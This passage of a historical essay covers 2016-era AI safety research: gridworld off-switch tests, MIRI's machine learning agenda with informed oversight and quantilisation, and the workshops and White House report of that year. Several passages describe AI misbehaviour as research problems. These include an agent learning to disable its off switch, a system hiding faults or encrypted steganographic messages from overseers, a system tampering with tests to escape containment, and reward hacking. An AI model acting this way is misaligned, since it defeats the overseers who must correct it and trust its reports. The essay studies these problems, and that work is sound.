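| Lava world | Cross safely after the bridge has moved by one cell | Both often ran into the lava or kept bumping into a wall |
| Friend or foe | Find the reward whether a friend, an enemy or chance has hidden it | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow eventually did badly against the enemy |
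| Island navigation | Never touch the water, even while learning | Both reached the goal, but entered the water more than 100 times |

The off-switch result agrees with the theory, but Rainbow passed only after a small change to its code. An interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up into a wall, and Rainbow had to record the move up. Had it recorded its intended move, it would have learned that going left sometimes leaves it stuck, as if the interruption were a property of the corridor. The safety of a "safely interruptible" algorithm can therefore depend on a detail as small as which move it records. A2C's behaviour also shows that a simple learner with no understanding of shutdown can learn to disable its off switch, though only because the researchers put a button within reach and gave it a million steps to learn the button's effect.

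Q-learning is safe to interrupt because it estimates how well the agent would do if it always followed its best policy, and so ignores an operator who sometimes overrides that policy. The whisky test shows the drawback, which is that Q-learning also ignores the effect of a drink that makes the agent unable to follow its best policy. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn about their best policy or the one they are actually following. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) disputes this explanation and extends Orseau and Armstrong's framework to many other ways of changing an agent's actions.

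Half of the problems judge an agent on a score it never sees, which could seem unfair. The tomato agent, for example, has no way to learn that the bucket isn't a legitimate way to water tomatoes. Leike and colleagues accepted that neither algorithm had any means of solving these problems, but replied that real designers will also leave things out of the reward, and that they wanted agents to follow its spirit. They also argued for putting specification first, because an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it, while an agent that falls into lava loses reward and so has an incentive to improve.

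The hidden score gave machine learning researchers something to measure, but its designers wrote a separate one for each small grid. An agent tuned to those nine scores might have learned nothing general, and Leike and colleagues said it would not count as progress. They chose the problems with very powerful future systems in mind and saw the grids as minimal checks that a safe algorithm should pass. Researchers have since run shutdown tests on language models too, giving a model a task and checking whether it interferes with an attempt to stop it.

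## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's machine learning agenda

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) restated the older worries for systems that learn from data. It set out eight research topics on how to make such systems do what their operators want. Yudkowsky, who had co-written "Corrigibility", wrote it with three MIRI colleagues, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch.

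The idea dates from about March 2016, according to *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a personal post by a researcher who had worked on the agenda (AAMLS stands for "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", the paper's title). The researcher had come to think that people in AI safety should spend more time on machine learning systems. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides for a talk that August, listed two assumptions: that future AI might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, might arrive soon.

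These were possibilities to prepare for, though not particularly welcome. In the discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor described these possibilities as a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which researchers would have little time and the technology would be hardly more principled than deep learning.

### What MIRI kept and what it changed

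Until then, MIRI had followed an agenda from 2014 about how an ideal reasoner should work. One topic was logical uncertainty, for example how confident a machine should be that the trillionth digit of pi is 7 before calculating it. Another was how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI hoped that a theory of these topics would allow much stronger guarantees about advanced AI than most people thought possible.

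MIRI announced the new agenda in *New paper* (2016) and planned to divide its research time about equally between it and the older agenda. It also renamed the older agenda from "Aligning superintelligence with human interests" to "Agent foundations for aligning machine intelligence with human interests".

The new agenda replaced the ideal reasoner with a learning system and drew on published machine learning research for nearly every topic, but the standard for a solution hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Yudkowsky had stated almost the same rule in 2001. They also still assumed the kind of planning system that Bostrom and Omohundro had described. If such a system understood its programmers, it would have a reason to hide any fault in its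 objective, because the programmers would fix a fault they found.

The table pairs the eight topics with the closest of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", following a chart in MIRI's announcement.

| MIRI's topic | What the system should do | Closest "concrete problem" |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ask when its training data leave the answer open | Distributional shift |
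| Robust human imitation | Do what a trusted person would have done | – |
| Informed oversight | Act in ways that an overseer can judge accurately | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Put a sandwich in the room instead of fooling the camera | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | Assume, when cooking from an empty fridge, that the cat is not food | – |
| Impact measures | Build a house without stripping the neighbours' houses for materials | Negative side effects |
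| Mild optimisation | Stop once it has done the job well enough | – |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources | – |

The two groups did not arrive at their overlapping ideas independently. Taylor and colleagues credited Christiano with many of the initial ideas, and Amodei and Olah with a few. The agendas differ because each group had a different kind of system in mind. Mild optimisation and averting instrumental incentives matter mostly for a system that can find extreme plans. Safe exploration, the one "concrete problem" that MIRI left out, matters even for a clumsy learner.

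Amodei and colleagues preferred to start with problems that had existing research to build on, while Taylor and colleagues spent more of their paper on directions that almost nobody had explored.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

Taylor and colleagues used another version of the tank story, in which the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better system would detect that a rule about tanks and a rule about brightness both fit the photographs, and would then request a person's judgment on an American tank in sunshine.

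In a 2008 method called "Knows What It Knows", or KWIK, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only if all of them agree. Otherwise it asks. In the simplest case, each reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 100 hypotheses, one of them correct, asks at most 99 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

MIRI wanted this kind of guarantee, but in 2016 efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, far more limited than those a neural network can represent. And if none of the hypotheses is correct, they may all give the same wrong answer. One variant partly allows for this, but the number of queries it makes can grow exponentially with the number of features in the data.

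Taylor and colleagues had in mind a system that, after a certain period, makes "zero significant mistakes". Amodei and colleagues wanted only for a speech recogniser's confidence to match its accuracy, so it could be wrong in a tenth of the cases where it reported 90% confidence.

### Informed oversight

Informed oversight concerns feedback that may be wrong because the system has hidden something, whereas scalable oversight, as the 2016 paper described it, concerns feedback that is impractical to give often. Suppose a person grades novels written by a program. The program might copy an existing novel and change the wording enough to evade a text search. Even a person far more intelligent than the program could miss this, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

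In a second example, a program that draws cats could hide a message in the least significant digits of each picture, which would look random anyway. If the program encrypts the message so that only the recipient can read it, no overseer, however intelligent, can distinguish it from noise.

Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. The novel-writing program, for instance, would list the books it had drawn on. Training would reward informative reports, even when they exposed plagiarism and lowered the novel's grade. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew what form a report should take if it also had to reveal kinds of misconduct the designers had not anticipated.

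### Mild optimisation and quantilisation

Bostrom's paperclip maker kept checking its 32 paperclips because its goal gave it no reason to stop. Asking for a result that is merely good enough can fail to solve this problem. For example, an agent might be required to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement.

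Taylor had proposed an alternative, quantilisation, the year before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her proposal, uses the example of an AI whose task is to win money on the stock market and which does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution *D*, such as the probability that a human trader would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. No action's probability can then rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*:

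*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Let *c*(*a*) be any cost, zero or more, that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*

Suppose the trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 strategies. The most profitable one would crash the market and cost other people $10 million, and the rest are harmless.

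| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the trader (*q* = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | $1 million |
| Maximiser | Certain | $10 million |

The method's main attraction is that it gives this protection even if the designer doesn't know about the crash. Taylor also proved that quantilisation does as well as any strategy that limits harm in this way. A quantiliser is unlikely to build a maximiser to do its work, as long as doing so is rare under *D*.

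But *D* has to be safe to sample from, and its top fraction has to contain actions that solve the task. If a human scientist has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for Parkinson's disease, *q* has to be about one billionth, and the expected harm could be a billion times the scientist's. Quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. Five moves in a row at *q* = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely as it was under *D*.

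Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a ceiling on hidden benefits. Suppose one of the trader's least profitable strategies would secretly do other people $10 million of good. The trader's expected hidden cost is now zero, because the good offsets the crash. The quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 discards that strategy and keeps the crash, so its expected cost is still $100,000, but the guarantee would limit it to ten times zero, which is zero. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs have a limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

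Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers imitated only the human demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward, and they beat the ordinary learner on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, imitating the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations helped the hopping robot considerably, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines" is therefore too generous.

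The best-of-*n* method that Gao and colleagues studied is similar to quantilisation. Choosing the best of *n* answers makes any given answer at most *n* times as likely as it was under the original model, so the same argument limits the expected hidden harm to *n* times that of the original model. With the 60,000 answers they tried, this limit is too loose to be much use. Quantilisation has remained mostly theoretical. An advocate of a different proposal for cautious AI, commenting on a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, described how to train a quantiliser as "an open problem".

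### The end of the agenda

Taylor presented the agenda at MIRI's colloquium in June 2016, and within nine months she was working on something else. In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* described her and two colleagues as studying how some idealised reasoning procedures could give rise to misaligned "subagents". MIRI also graded its progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It classed most work on the machine learning agenda as either error tolerance (limiting the harm from a faulty objective) or value specification. For 2016, it had predicted a 3 in both categories but gave itself a 1 in error tolerance and a 2 in value specification. It predicted a 1 in both for 2017.

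Taylor and LaVictoire then left MIRI, as its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported. In November 2018, MIRI wrote in *2017 in review* (2018) that it still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It attributed no 2017 result to the agenda. Carey's MIRI-supported paper on the Berkeley assistance game bears on instrumental incentives, but MIRI listed it under agent foundations.

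The paper had some influence elsewhere. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for learning reward functions from users' feedback, lists the paper among the earlier work it builds on. The paper also reappeared as a book chapter, Taylor (2020), *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems*.

When researchers left the agenda, MIRI could have found replacements but chose to put people on other work, so a lack of staff does not fully explain why the agenda ended. The agenda lost its lead author and one of her three co-authors, and MIRI attributed the largest gap between its planned and actual spending in 2017 to researchers leaving the project. But four full-time researchers joined at about the same time, and MIRI raised more than two and a half times as much money in 2017 as in 2016.

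MIRI's public statements suggest that it did believe current methods were the right thing to study. By April 2017 its senior staff expected AGI sooner than before, so MIRI gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would resemble existing machine learning. It was hiring software engineers, and its new projects involved much more programming. It kept many of the results private, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work continued the agenda's themes.

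A milder version of this explanation fits better. The machine learning agenda was one of several approaches MIRI was pursuing, so slow progress was enough reason to cut back on it. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, an online question session, Taylor described three ways to work on AI whose design nobody yet knows, all of which MIRI was using. Researchers can ask how they would safely use a very capable learning system without knowing how it works inside, concentrate on the types of AI that look most promising, or work out what good reasoning is and design algorithms to match.

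The problems themselves were probably the main reason for the slow progress. *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* describes them as theoretical, and the systems they concern as "hypothetical". In 2016 no learning system could plot against its overseer, so nobody could test a defence against one that did. Some topics allowed small experiments. Taylor and colleagues suggested testing mild optimisation in Atari-like games with exploitable glitches, and Carey later did something similar with pinball. But they had also written that a solution is unsatisfactory if it works on modern systems but would predictably fail on highly capable ones, so a good score in such a game would have been little evidence that a method met their standard. MIRI had begun to study machine learning systems without adopting the field's habit of accepting partial results and building on them. Christiano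 and Amodei did not hold their 2017 experiments on human feedback to MIRI's standard, and publishing them gave other researchers a working method to improve.

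## The workshops of 2016 and the White House report

The colloquium where Taylor presented MIRI's agenda was one of several meetings in 2016 between people who worried about superintelligence and researchers who worked on ordinary AI systems. MIRI hosted the colloquium in its own offices, and the other meetings took place at two large machine learning conferences and at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The White House co-sponsored part of the Pittsburgh meeting, and in October it published a report on AI that quoted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at length and played down superintelligence.

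| Meeting | Place and dates in 2016 | Organisers | How people took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI | Berkeley, 27 May to 17 June | MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | They applied, and could come for a single talk |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | New York, 23 June; Barcelona, 9 December | Mostly university researchers | They submitted papers or attended the conference |
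| Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence | Pittsburgh, 27 and 28 June | Carnegie Mellon, with the White House as co-sponsor on the second day | The organisers chose the speakers, and the second day was public |

Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, took part in all three events. He gave a talk at the colloquium in May, helped to organise the New York workshop on 23 June and spoke in Pittsburgh five days later. The audiences were otherwise quite different, and the organisers presented the older worries to them differently.

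### A month at MIRI's offices

MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* (2016) describes the themes the two institutes chose for each week of the colloquium. The first was transparency, or how people can understand what goes on inside an AI system. The second was robustness and error-tolerance, or how to make sure that when a system fails, it fails in a way people will notice. The third was preference specification, the problem of getting a program to do what its designer meant. The fourth was an agent's effects on its surroundings and on other agents. A widely used spam filter, for example, changes the email it receives, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past it.

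Some of these descriptions start with a problem from ordinary machine learning and end with one of the older worries. The description of the second week starts with distributional shift, in which the usual guarantees about learning fail when the test data do not resemble the training data. It ends with the possibility that a system capable of means-end reasoning may have a reason to hide failures that would get it shut down, which is Omohundro's argument about the off switch. A researcher could work on distributional shift for years without meeting the second problem, because changes in the data are not deliberately hidden.

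Of the 18 speakers, four worked for MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute and 11 came from other universities. Some of the 11, including Russell, Christiano and Hadfield-Menell, were already working on long-term problems. Others gave talks that would have suited any machine learning seminar. On 1 June, Stefano Ermon of Stanford explained how to estimate probabilities with guaranteed accuracy in models with very many variables. The next day, Jim Babcock spoke about containing artificial general intelligence. People will have to test such a system before they trust it, but a misbehaving one might tamper with the test to reach the internet or falsify the results.

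The third week had a similar mixture. Tom Everitt of the Australian National University proposed a way to remove an agent's incentive to wirehead. On the same day, Jaan Altosaar of Princeton and Columbia presented a way to fix a problem with a statistical method that can go wrong from poorly chosen starting values. His summary of the talk does not mention safety.

In the last week, Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan made the most direct connection between present and future systems. Algorithms already did a large share of the trading on financial markets, so economists had some evidence of how automated agents affect market stability. He suggested that rules for markets with AI traders might offer lessons for autonomous agents in general.

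Andrew Critch of MIRI studied a more abstract problem, in which two agents might destroy each other. He modelled their first meeting as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. In his version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program designed in 2004 cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would betray an opponent that differed in one trivial detail. Critch used a new theorem in mathematical logic to design a less fragile rule for when to cooperate.

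The organisers left plenty of time for these people to talk. Mondays and Tuesdays had almost no fixed programme, and at weekends participants split into small groups to start joint projects. The colloquium was free, and MIRI offered some help with travel and hotels. But everyone there had chosen to apply to an event at MIRI, and participants could attend just one talk. The programme shows that established researchers were willing to speak alongside long-term theorists, but it is weak evidence of what those researchers thought of the theories.

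### Cars, surgery and the long run

The conference workshops had to attract people with no prior interest in MIRI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) hold one-day workshops on particular topics. Workshop organisers invite a few speakers and publish a call for papers, which researchers can use to judge whether their work would fit.

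Jacob Steinhardt sent out the call for the New York workshop in April 2016, two months before the publication of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, asked how to be confident that a system that has performed well will keep doing so when its inputs are new, or when someone has designed them to mislead it. His examples were "autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants". He also set a larger aim, "ensuring AI systems are robust and beneficial in the long run".

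Readers who knew the Future of Life Institute's open letter would have recognised "robust and beneficial" from its title. The phrase probably sounded like ordinary optimism to anyone else. The call, like the letter, therefore suited people whether or not they worried about superintelligence.

The questions that followed worked the same way. One was how an autonomous agent should act in a radically new situation, "especially given uncertainty about the loss function". A loss function is the function a system tries to minimise, so uncertainty about it is close to Russell's second principle, that a machine should be unsure what people want. But a specialist in distributional shift could write a good paper on new situations and ignore the clause about the loss function.

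Two of the six organisers, Taylor and Critch, came from MIRI. The others were Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Dietterich of Oregon State University and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists their workshop as one of 12 that day, including ones on privacy, educational software and discovering music. Its shortened description of their workshop omits the surgical assistants but keeps the phrase about the long run.

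The second workshop took place in Barcelona in December. None of the five organisers was from MIRI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the Berkeley papers on assistance games, had joined, as had David Duvenaud of Toronto. The call, also titled *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), kept the examples of cars and surgical assistants but no longer mentioned the long run. Instead, the organisers asked how to deploy autonomous systems on a scale too large for people to monitor properly, and hoped for assurances that would hold as systems gained "autonomy and complexity".

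The organisers still included long-term problems in the new call, adding "value learning" to the list of topics and asking how a system should act when it is uncertain about its own value function. But readers no longer needed to think about the distant future to see the point of the call's questions. The sponsors were Open Philanthropy and two Cambridge-based centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

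The conference's own description, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, leaves out value learning and lists the remaining four topics: robustness, awareness of the system's own limits, adaptation and monitoring. The subject was still on the programme, though. Anca Dragan, who had worked with Hadfield-Menell on assistance games, gave an invited talk called *Learning Reliable Objectives* (Dragan, 2016). Her title described the Berkeley programme's main concern as a kind of reliability. Another invited speaker, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, covered a much more familiar topic in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016). Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network will misclassify them. The panel discussed *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*

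According to CSER, the Barcelona workshop featured 29 papers "in AI safety". The centre wanted such workshops to embed safety in the wider field and to give researchers somewhere to publish. But neither call for papers uses the phrase "AI safety", so an author could submit work on corrupted data, for example, and have a sponsor count it as a safety paper. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about the 2015 grants, that existing work could easily be relabelled. The number of papers is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers had taken up new problems.

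In its report on the conference, the Future of Life Institute considered two other events there near-term, one on machine learning and the law and one on interpreting complex models, and wrote that "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" also covered long-term problems. The workshop was still a small part of the conference. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016) lists 28 workshops for that day. Abbeel and Satinder Singh, both co-investigators at Russell's centre, helped run a different one, on deep reinforcement learning.

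ICML hosted the workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, again in 2017. That year's description put more weight on the "complex human factors" that affect whether people can use or monitor a system successfully. This emphasis was a little closer to Raji and Dobbe's later work on inattentive drivers and lax managers, and further from the older framing's focus on a single powerful agent.

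### Two days in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon University and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a workshop on AI safety. Carnegie Mellon's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a practical reason for it: many technical leaders saw confidence in safety as the main limit on the use of AI. Its example is a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. The organisers hoped to get AI researchers to work with the engineers who certify critical systems and the companies that would use them.

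The fullest account of the talks is a set of notes by an attendee interested in long-term risk. The attendee warned that the notes are a selection of remarks on that subject, and so make superintelligence seem to have come up more often than it did. The notes also don't separate the two days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) shows that Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore, Richard Mallah and Dario Amodei all spoke on 27 June, at a technical meeting that the university hosted separately. Dietterich spoke on 28 June, when the White House co-sponsored the event. No one from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute gave a talk that day.

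By the attendee's account, Horvitz, of Microsoft, spent most of his talk on errors that a system's designers have not anticipated. He suggested combining several models and investigating any problem that shows up in one of them. He also discussed wireheading, which he thought designers could guard against. Then he called superintelligence the elephant in the room, and some of the audience laughed. He said scientists should engage with the public's fears and with the experts who shared them, but didn't say whether he thought the fears were reasonable.

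Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, expected AI to save many lives, for example by preventing road accidents. But he feared that one widely reported accident could turn the public against AI and halt research, and he thought this could happen within a year or two. He also raised the trade-offs that engineers would have to write into software, such as how many deer a self-driving car should be allowed to hit to protect its driver. In the panel afterwards, he wanted to keep unintended failures separate from scenarios about superintelligence.

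Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, came closest to the older framing. He said that a complex AI could adopt intermediate goals its designers never intended, and that a small error in its values could have very bad results. He added that an AI which explores the world freely will eventually discover facts about itself, and might then hack its reward or escape control. The audience listened quietly, and nobody asked him about his talk in the panel that followed.

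Amodei covered many of the same topics and was better received, at least by the people who later wrote the government's report. He mostly summarised "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", including the problems of flawed objectives and reward hacking. He thought the public paid too much attention to superintelligence, which he treated as an extreme case of accident risk. He said it was too early to work on that case directly, and that anyone concerned about it should begin with the safety of current systems. The next speaker, Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon, also wanted to deal with existing problems before discussing the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

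On the second day, Dietterich said that AI researchers had paid too little attention to safety and had to change. He distinguished errors that a system's model allows for from events the model leaves out. To handle such omissions, he recommended running several models side by side and searching creatively for flaws, although such a search can never prove a system safe. He also proposed giving a system more than one definition of the same concept and requiring it to check an object against all of them before acting.

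Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which public opposition largely kept European farmers from planting. When someone asked whether countries racing to develop AI should be fast and risky or slow and secure, the audience laughed again. John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, answered that they should be fast and secure.

The attendee was surprised that almost nobody took long-term safety seriously, and suspected that most people there knew of it only from newspaper articles quoting Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The attendee spoke to about a dozen people from outside the long-term organisations and later admitted not having asked any of them directly about the research. Audience reactions are also hard to interpret, because people may laugh out of embarrassment or stay silent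 because they agree.

The evidence about the meeting's purpose is firmer, because the official description and the attendee's notes agree. Moore and Grotto feared that an accident caused by systems such as cars and medical software would make the public lose trust in AI, and the organisers wanted safety engineers to help prevent it. This framing differs from both Bostrom's and that of "Concrete Problems". It gives researchers a strong motive to make systems reliable, but also a motive to discourage talk of superintelligence, since part of the aim was to avoid frightening the public.

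The attendee thought "Concrete Problems" made much the same points as MIRI's work, and that mainstream researchers had received it better because it used different language. Amodei's and Mallah's talks are a small test of this idea, because both covered reward hacking for the same audience on the same day. But Amodei also worked at Google and had experiments to propose, so the wording may not explain the difference in reception.

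### Advice to the White House

In June 2016 the OSTP also asked the public for comments on AI and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects extracts about safety and the long-term future. The extracts overstate how much the respondents as a whole cared about these subjects but show how differently people described the same problems.

Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom's book presented it, but he still called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, with public money for research. He thought this discipline could learn from other branches of engineering because losing control of an AI system was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems".

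Omohundro and Bostrom would have disputed that comparison, because an aircraft's autopilot can fail badly but does not figure out that the pilot is about to switch it off. Smith was mainly concerned about speed and scale. Automated traders, for instance, already made decisions faster than anyone could check them, and he wanted the government to consider limits in such cases. The speakers in Pittsburgh were not prepared to go that far, and in one panel there, nobody would say that the government should regulate the design of AI systems.

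Bostrom's submission for the Future of Humanity Institute recommended four "shovel ready" research topics for dealing with long-term concerns: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and value learning. Scalable oversight and reward hacking come from the list in "Concrete Problems", while interruptibility refers to the work of Orseau and Armstrong, and value learning to that of the Berkeley group. The submission illustrated reward hacking with a system that causes problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them, an example similar to the cleaning robot examples in "Concrete Problems".

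X, the Google offshoot that had worked on self-driving cars, recommended nearly the same research for a different reason. Alex Kozak wrote that the five topics in "Concrete Problems" were "the right technical challenges" for companies that wanted better and safer products. Within a few months of the paper's publication, both X and a philosopher worried about superintelligence had asked the government to take an interest in scalable oversight and reward hacking.

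In his submission for MIRI, Andrew Critch raised a point that this agreement left out. He argued that machine learning researchers usually build something and see what happens, and that this is the wrong way to approach the final development of a superintelligent machine. He said they should learn from computer security, where teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. X did not suggest a change of method in the parts of its submission that MIRI quotes.

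Some respondents rejected the whole subject. The US Chamber of Commerce claimed that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. The older argument does not depend on sentience, since Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to protect itself whether or not it feels anything. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and school debating clubs. The AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, thought superhuman intelligence was decades away and might never arrive.

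Industry was divided, though. Manuel Beltran of Boeing saw obvious benefits in specialised AI but "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in artificial general intelligence. He also worried that the rich and powerful might one day make software copies of their own brains. Goodfellow, writing for OpenAI, asked for public funding for research on systems that learn what their users want, so that researchers could work on the problem before something serious went wrong.

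### The report of October 2016

The White House gave its own view on 12 October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee that prepared the report. He had also opened the public day in Pittsburgh.

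The council thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. It described the idea of an intelligence explosion fairly, and noted that some influential business leaders feared one. It mentioned in a footnote that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but this took 40 years. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

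The White House report said that in the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not fears about speculative risks were justified. It said the best way to prepare for those risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities. Amodei said something very similar in Pittsburgh about where researchers should start.

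The argument works well for some policies. A government can fund research on reward hacking without deciding when superintelligence will arrive. But the argument is less convincing about what to do as AI systems approach human ability. If the fears are justified, someone has to decide who may build such a system and what evidence of safety developers must produce first, and better rules for self-driving cars would not answer those questions.

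The council partly allowed for this by recommending that the government watch for signs of rapid progress. Its officials had asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting close. Some named a single system that could handle a much wider range of tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework. Others expected researchers to unify separate methods, or to solve a particular technical problem, such as applying what a system learns in one task to many others. In an interview with *Wired* that autumn, President Obama also thought it somewhat prudent to look for such benchmarks, but he expected later generations to have time to work out a response.

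The council relied heavily on the Pittsburgh talks in its discussion of safety. It reported Moore's argument that extensive testing is the best protection, because nobody fully understands how a learned system reaches its answers. Developers should write a long list of bad outcomes and build a separate test for each. The council's example was the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. The software had been right about a high percentage of photos overall, so only a test aimed at human faces would have revealed the problem.

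Moore's method requires somebody to think of each bad outcome beforehand, a weakness that Amodei and colleagues saw in a list of penalties for a cleaning robot. It also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does afterwards. This was reasonable for photo software in 2016, but it would not hold for the machine Bostrom described, which would pass every test on the list because it behaves well until nobody can stop it.

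The council then quoted all five questions from the overview section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", along with the examples of the vase, the mop and the lost phones. It said that several speakers had referred to the paper, which was less than four months old. No other research on AI safety got as much space in that part of the report. The council considered the general problem behind the five examples to be how to give machines common sense.

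This summary leaves out one of the main arguments in Amodei and colleagues' paper, that a robot with the wrong objective will do harm even if it understands the world perfectly. More common sense might help with safe exploration, since the robot would know that a wet mop is dangerous near a socket, but it would not correct the objective. The council recast the problem of specifying a machine's objective as one of improving its knowledge, which most AI researchers already regarded as their job.

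The council also connected safety with fairness, which Amodei and colleagues had set aside as a separate subject. It described an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a system to detect false names. Invented names are often unusual, so the system learns to flag any first name that appears only once in its data. If the data contain 100,000 people, including a minority of 200 who use their own traditional names, many of those names will appear only once. The system will wrongly reject them, even though the data represent the population accurately and nobody intended any harm. This error fits the definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems" rather well, which suggests that the boundary between the two subjects was less clear than the paper implied.

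The council ended the chapter by recommending that AI professionals and safety professionals work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It compared AI to young branches of engineering that still rely on the intuition of talented builders, and thought AI needed the established theory and professional training that engineers already had for bridges and aircraft. The AAAI had asked for almost the same thing. Yudkowsky had too, in a sense, though he was concerned with a far more dangerous kind of machine.

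MIRI called the report "very promising" and drew attention to its line about investing in research on longer-term capabilities. A sceptic could just as easily have quoted the same paragraph's advice that superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Both sides could also find support in the 2015 open letter, but the letter avoided the subject of superintelligence, while the report discussed it openly and gave a reason for setting it aside.

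### Later workshops

By 2019, workshop organisers could say openly that they wanted to bring near-term and long-term researchers together. Viktoriya Krakovna, the first author of DeepMind's paper on relative reachability, helped to run a workshop called Safe ML at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to her *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), the organisers sorted the field into specification, robustness and assurance, and put near-term and long-term problems under each heading. Specification included reward hacking and fairness, while assurance, which means monitoring and controlling what a system does, included interruptibility and privacy.

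About 100 people came. Krakovna sorted the 35 accepted papers by topic:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Five of the papers, or one in seven, were about long-term problems, although the workshop's organisers had set out to attract such papers. Adversarial examples were then a very popular subject, and the workshop gave researchers working on them another place to publish. One of the five long-term papers reported Carey's tests of quantilisation. Another, by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed regulating AI through private companies under government supervision, and was not machine learning research.

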